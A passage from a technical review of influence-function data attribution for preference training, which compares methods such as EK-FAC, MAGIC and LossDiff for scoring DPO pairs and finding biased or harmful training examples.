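Bae and colleagues argue that the first three gaps reflect a difference in what is being estimated, not errors in the estimate. They define a modified training problem, the proximal Bregman objective, for which the damped formula is correct to first order. Training on this objective starts from the trained weights, counts one example slightly more, and penalizes changes to the weights and to the model's predictions on the training data.

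For preference pairs, the penalty on predictions has a simple form. Let $p_i^s = \sigma(m_i^s)$ be the probability that the trained model gives to the chosen response in pair $i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability under new parameters $\theta$. The penalty works out to

$$D_i(\theta) = p_i^s \log\frac{p_i^s}{p_i} + (1-p_i^s)\log\frac{1-p_i^s}{1-p_i},$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Minimizing it is equivalent to training on the model's own probabilities instead of the human labels. A pair with a margin of 2, for example, gets a label of 88% for the chosen response and 12% for the other. The trained model already fits these labels perfectly, wherever training stopped. The full problem is

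$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_k(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters. At $\theta^s$, the slope of $D_i$ with respect to the margin is zero, so the term with $\nabla^2 m$ vanishes and the second derivative of the first sum is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The parameters therefore move at the rate

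$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_k(\theta^s).$$

This is the damped influence formula, and its derivation does not assume that training converged or that the loss is convex in the weights. It also covers DPO, with the implicit margin in place of $m$. *Steering by Influence* makes the same point for language models trained with cross-entropy.

A score read this way estimates how the finished model would change if we gave pair $k$ a little more weight while otherwise keeping the model's current judgments. Leave-one-out retraining shows how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the pair. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with both results on handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlations for the change in test loss.

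| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Further training from the trained weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals per network, chance alone gives a correlation of about 0.23, positive or negative, so the first column shows no sign that the estimates predict the results of retraining. Noise may explain part of this failure, since each network was retrained only once for each removed example.

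The usual reply to criticism that the estimates are unreliable is now that influence functions are "giving accurate answers to a different question". *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applies EK-FAC to language models, cites four studies that found influence functions inaccurate and then adopts the proximal interpretation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) measures the effects of groups of examples against the proximal response instead of the response to the reweighted training objective.

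This reply is only partly satisfying, because a high correlation with the proximal response shows that the approximations inside the formula work, but a developer who plans to delete pairs and retrain needs to predict the results of retraining. Stronger damping reduces the linearization and solver errors, so the scores match the proximal response better, but it also widens the proximity gap.

The warm-start gap may be smaller for preference training than for digit classification, where the network starts from random weights. A retrained reward model or DPO policy starts from the same supervised model as before, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. Nobody appears to have measured the gap for preference training.

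### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces an effect large enough to stand out from the noise. The linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes, tests attribution methods in this way:

1. Draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it.
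4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the measured values.

In symbols,

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{Q(\hat\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{k\in S_j}\mathcal{I}(k)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $\hat\theta_{S_j}$ are the parameters after training on subset $S_j$. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. If there are only four models and the scores swap the middle two, the result is 0.8. Researchers usually average the score over many queries.

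Quirke and colleagues computed it for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 50 test passages as queries and retrained the model 400 times. The last column below gives the chance that a method correctly predicts which of two retrained models has the higher loss. It is derived from Quirke and colleagues' Pearson correlations, assuming that predicted and measured values follow a joint normal distribution.

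| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Pearson correlation | Chance of ordering two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 | 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 | 57% |

MAGIC does full unrolling. It saves the state of training as it goes, then backpropagates the query loss through the entire run to get its derivative with respect to each example's weight. SOURCE approximates this by splitting the run into a few segments and treating gradients and curvature as constant within each. EK-FAC and TrackStar each use a single checkpoint, and TrackStar also compresses the gradients of each part of the network to 1,024 numbers.

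MAGIC's scores are also first-order estimates, and the test adds them up in the same way, yet they predict retraining almost perfectly. So neither the first-order approximation nor the adding up can be causing much error in this experiment. Most of EK-FAC's error must come from summarizing a whole training run with one checkpoint and an approximate curvature matrix. However, the subsets were random, and the effects of similar pairs may not add up as neatly.

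Following the training run also makes estimates for single examples more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 512 sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out a different sequence and changing nothing else. On average, MAGIC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.833 with the changes in loss. A related method that accounts for the AdamW optimizer reached 0.845. These figures describe one run, and the same examples might have different effects in a run with a different data order.

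MAGIC and SOURCE require access to the training run. Quirke and colleagues note that when only the final model is public, both methods are limited to fine-tuning that the user carries out. Their version of MAGIC can keep compute proportional to the length of the run if disk space grows with the square root of that length. It is practical for models well beyond GPT-2's size, and they applied it to a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA to find the training tokens that contributed most to its knowledge of biosecurity. Filtering out the top 10% of tokens raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

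MAGIC only needs a differentiable loss, so in principle it should also work for DPO or a reward model. It would avoid both the curvature matrix and the cross-terms between responses that complicate EK-FAC.

### No published score for preference pairs

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a linear datamodeling score for a Bradley-Terry or DPO loss. The WikiText figures are a poor substitute because they are for a next-token loss on ordinary text. They also don't cover DataInf, the method Min and colleagues used on preference pairs.

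The closest published test outside supervised training comes from reinforcement learning. *RL-IF* (2026) computes linear datamodeling scores for PPO on two simulated control tasks. It removes 100 random subsets of 4,096 training records each and retrains 32 times per subset because chance events in the simulation affect every run. The records contain a simulated agent's experience rather than human comparisons.

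*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) scores DPO pairs and uses the scores to filter pairs during training. To test the scores, it corrupts 20% or 40% of the training pairs by swapping labels or mismatching responses, then measures accuracy on clean held-out pairs. A filter could do well on this test by catching the corrupted pairs, even if its scores for the other pairs were inaccurate.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *DATE-LM* that such scores are rare for language models because the test takes hundreds of training runs, which they consider infeasible beyond fairly small models. But the test should be feasible on a small preference model. Training on 100 random halves of a 5,000-pair dataset takes as much compute as 50 runs on the full dataset. Repeating each run with several seeds would multiply that, but the total would still be manageable for a model with 0.6 billion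 parameters.

### Why middling pairs helped most

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct published test of influence scores under DPO. They sampled 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B on the training pairs with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they scored every training pair by the dot product of its gradient with the validation gradient, using the convention that high scores mark helpful pairs.

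They then divided the pairs into thirds by score and continued training from the checkpoint on one third at a time:

| Third used for further training | Loss on test pairs | Average margin on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle scores | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Highest scores | Fell at first, then rose | Kept rising |

The results in the bottom row are consistent. A wider margin means a lower loss on any single pair, but the average margin and the average loss can still rise together. Suppose two test pairs both have a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If training moves the margins to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. The first pair's loss could fall by at most 0.31, while the second pair's loss rose to 2.13. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring pairs caused overfitting, making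 the model very confident about a few pairs at the expense of many others.

They attribute this to the validation set. Preferences are subjective, so a gradient computed from a few thousand labels is an imperfect guide to what people want, and the pairs that match it most closely may be matching its quirks. Their remedy is the truncated influence function, which discards both ends of the ranking:

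$$\text{TIF}(k) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \delta_{\text{small}} < \text{IF}(k) < \delta_{\text{large}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A simpler explanation for the overfitting is that influence scores predict only the effect of a small change. Training on the highest-scoring third did lower the test loss at first, as predicted, and the loss rose only after many more steps on pairs that all pushed the model in a similar direction. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the validation pairs, so subjective labels should have affected both alike.

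Leaving out the curvature matrix probably made the problem worse, because dot products favor directions that many pairs share. The experiment is good evidence against training only on the pairs with the highest dot products. It is weaker evidence that the scores are inaccurate for individual pairs, and it doesn't show whether scores computed with the curvature matrix would have the same problem.

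### Two proxies that need only forward passes

Scoring the 5,000 pairs on the one-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on one H100 processor. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for scores that need no gradients and found two that correlate with influence.

The first, LossDiff, uses an auxiliary model that continues training on the validation pairs. A pair's score is its loss under the current model minus its loss under the auxiliary one:

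$$\text{LossDiff}(k) = \ell_k(\theta) - \ell_k(\theta_{\text{val}}).$$

One small gradient step on the validation loss gives $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\nabla Q$. To first order, the difference in loss between $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{val}}$ is $\eta\,\nabla Q^\top\nabla\ell_k$, which is the dot-product score multiplied by the learning rate. This is why LossDiff can approximate influence scores. On the Qwen model, its rank correlation with them was 0.80.

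The second proxy is the implicit reward margin (IRM), which is the pair's DPO margin under the current model. On the Llama model, its rank correlation with influence was 0.66. This is more surprising, because the margin doesn't use the validation set and a large margin shrinks a pair's gradient.

The likely reason is that the training and validation pairs came from the same source. If the policy has moved a short distance $\Delta\theta$ from the reference, the margin of pair $k$ is approximately $\beta\,u_k^\top\Delta\theta$. It therefore measures how well the pair agrees with the direction that training has taken so far. If the validation gradient favors the same direction, the influence score is roughly proportional to

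$$\big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)\,m_k.$$

This expression is −1.76 at a margin of −2, 0 at a margin of 0, 0.24 at 2 and 0.07 at 4. It is strongly negative for pairs that the model ranks against their labels and slightly positive for the rest, which is enough to produce a clear correlation. It peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then falls, so the margin should be better at finding harmful pairs than at ordering helpful ones.

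By the same reasoning, the margin would fail at finding a specific bias, because a pair's margin is the same whether the developer is worried about length or flattery. Ranking pairs by margin is the DPO counterpart of ranking them by the confidence score in Min and colleagues' experiments, which was much worse than influence at finding planted length bias. LossDiff depends on the query, so a developer could look for length bias by training the auxiliary model on pairs in which the shorter response won, but nobody seems to have tested it on a specific bias.

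Together, the two proxies took about 5 minutes to compute on the Llama model. That time covers only the forward passes, not the training of the auxiliary model.

### Does better training confirm the scores?

The final method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if it scores in the middle of the range on both proxies. Zhang and colleagues used it to select 52% to 64% of the training pairs for five models with up to eight billion parameters. A language model then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the supervised model it started from. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, the win rate averaged over four benchmarks was 77.8% with all the data, 75.0% with a random 64% and 86.6% with the selected 64%. Training on the discarded pairs gave worse results than training on all the data.

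The selection clearly helps, but this doesn't show that it tracks influence closely. Zhang and colleagues report that the sets chosen using LossDiff-IRM and the truncated influence scores overlap by 0.70 to 0.78, where 1 means the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. Two unrelated selections that each kept 60% of the pairs would overlap by 0.60 on average. If the sets in this comparison were about that size, the agreement was only moderately better than chance.

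The more convincing check is on Pythia-410M, the only model small enough to train on data selected by the influence scores themselves. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 73.5% with all the data to 86.2% with the truncated influence scores and 85.2% with the proxies. But the gain could come mostly from discarding the lowest-scoring pairs, which any reasonable filter would remove. The upper and lower cutoffs moved together in the main test of the cutoffs, so it does not isolate the benefit of dropping the highest-scoring pairs.

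Swapping up to 40% of the validation labels reduced the method's performance, but it often still did better than training on all the data. The pairwise gradient may explain this. If a share $r$ of the labels is wrong at random, a validation pair's average gradient changes from $-(1-\sigma(m))\nabla m$ to $-(1-\sigma(m)-r)\nabla m$. At a margin of 0 and $r = 0.4$, the gradient shrinks to a fifth of its length but keeps its direction. For pairs that the model already ranks confidently, however, the sign reverses. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than a bias shared by labelers, which would push the gradient in the same wrong direction each time.

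### Differences between models, or just noise?

Above all, Zhang and colleagues stress that the value of a preference pair depends on the model. The sets their method selected overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. Noisy scores would also make the selected sets differ between models, so this claim needs a baseline.

In Paulo and colleagues' experiments with supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, gradient-cosine scores depended far more on the choice of model than on the random seed. Scores from the same model trained with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the rank correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

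Retraining suggests that the differences between models' scores are not all noise, because filtering a model's data by its own scores generally changed its behavior more than filtering by another model's scores. A developer who moves to a new base model should therefore recompute the scores.

### Scores that follow form

Another worry is that gradients may mostly reflect an answer's format. Kim and colleagues rewrote the questions of five benchmarks into seven formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, and structured data, and found that gradients follow an answer's format rather than its task. This held for eight models from four families, from early in pretraining until after DPO.

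The bias also appears in data used in practice. Kim and colleagues examined the training examples that LESS selected for three benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For a reasoning benchmark, worked solutions were 2.4 times as common.

Kim and colleagues point out that training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark scores. An influence score is meant to estimate the change in the query, so if a model loses points by answering in sentences where a letter is required, examples with letter answers should score highly. The finding undermines the interpretation that a high-scoring example taught the model a skill, which is a separate claim from the example lowering the loss.

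This study also used gradients without a curvature correction. Very many examples share a format, so the training loss should curve steeply along directions related to format, and an inverse Hessian would reduce the weight of those directions. How much this would help is unknown.

In preference data, influence scores that reflect format are more of a problem for studying flattery than length, because length is itself part of a reply's format. To check flattery scores, a developer could write the validation pairs twice, once as one-sentence replies and once as long formatted ones. If the top-ranked training pairs differ between the two versions, the scores probably reflect format.

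Attribution methods can also struggle to find unsafe training data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested whether attribution methods could find them. The methods performed substantially worse when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style but teach the opposite behavior. In some of their tests, simple classifiers matched or beat attribution, though someone has to specify the problem in advance to use a classifier.

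### A mixture with known answers

Rosser and Lee knew which examples were harmful in their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations. For each method, the table shows how many of the harmful examples it found and how the retrained model behaved.

| Method | Share of harmful examples found | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
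| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The difference between 13.9% and 12.2% in the last column is about one standard error with 800 sampled answers per model, so removing data with EK-FAC was not clearly better than removing it at random. The activation method left more harmful examples in the data than EK-FAC did, yet it halved the rate of harmful answers. An accurate influence method should have missed some harmful examples but removed the ones that contributed most to harmful answers.

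Paulo and colleagues trained a model on equal parts good and bad advice and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. WildGuard separated the two kinds of advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached 0.917. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behavior at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Bad examples are not all equally harmful, so a score can be worse at recognizing them but better at finding the influential ones.

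To test the whole ranking, they also sorted a dataset of bad advice by influence, divided it into ten equal parts and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. In between, the rate mostly followed the predicted order. This resembles a coarse linear datamodeling test, but with groups chosen by score instead of at random.

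The two experiments used different models and training data, and possibly different queries. Paulo and colleagues used the judge-scored query described earlier. They trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, which made their result less vulnerable to chance. Running both kinds of query on the same mixture would show how much of EK-FAC's poor result came from the query and how much from the method.
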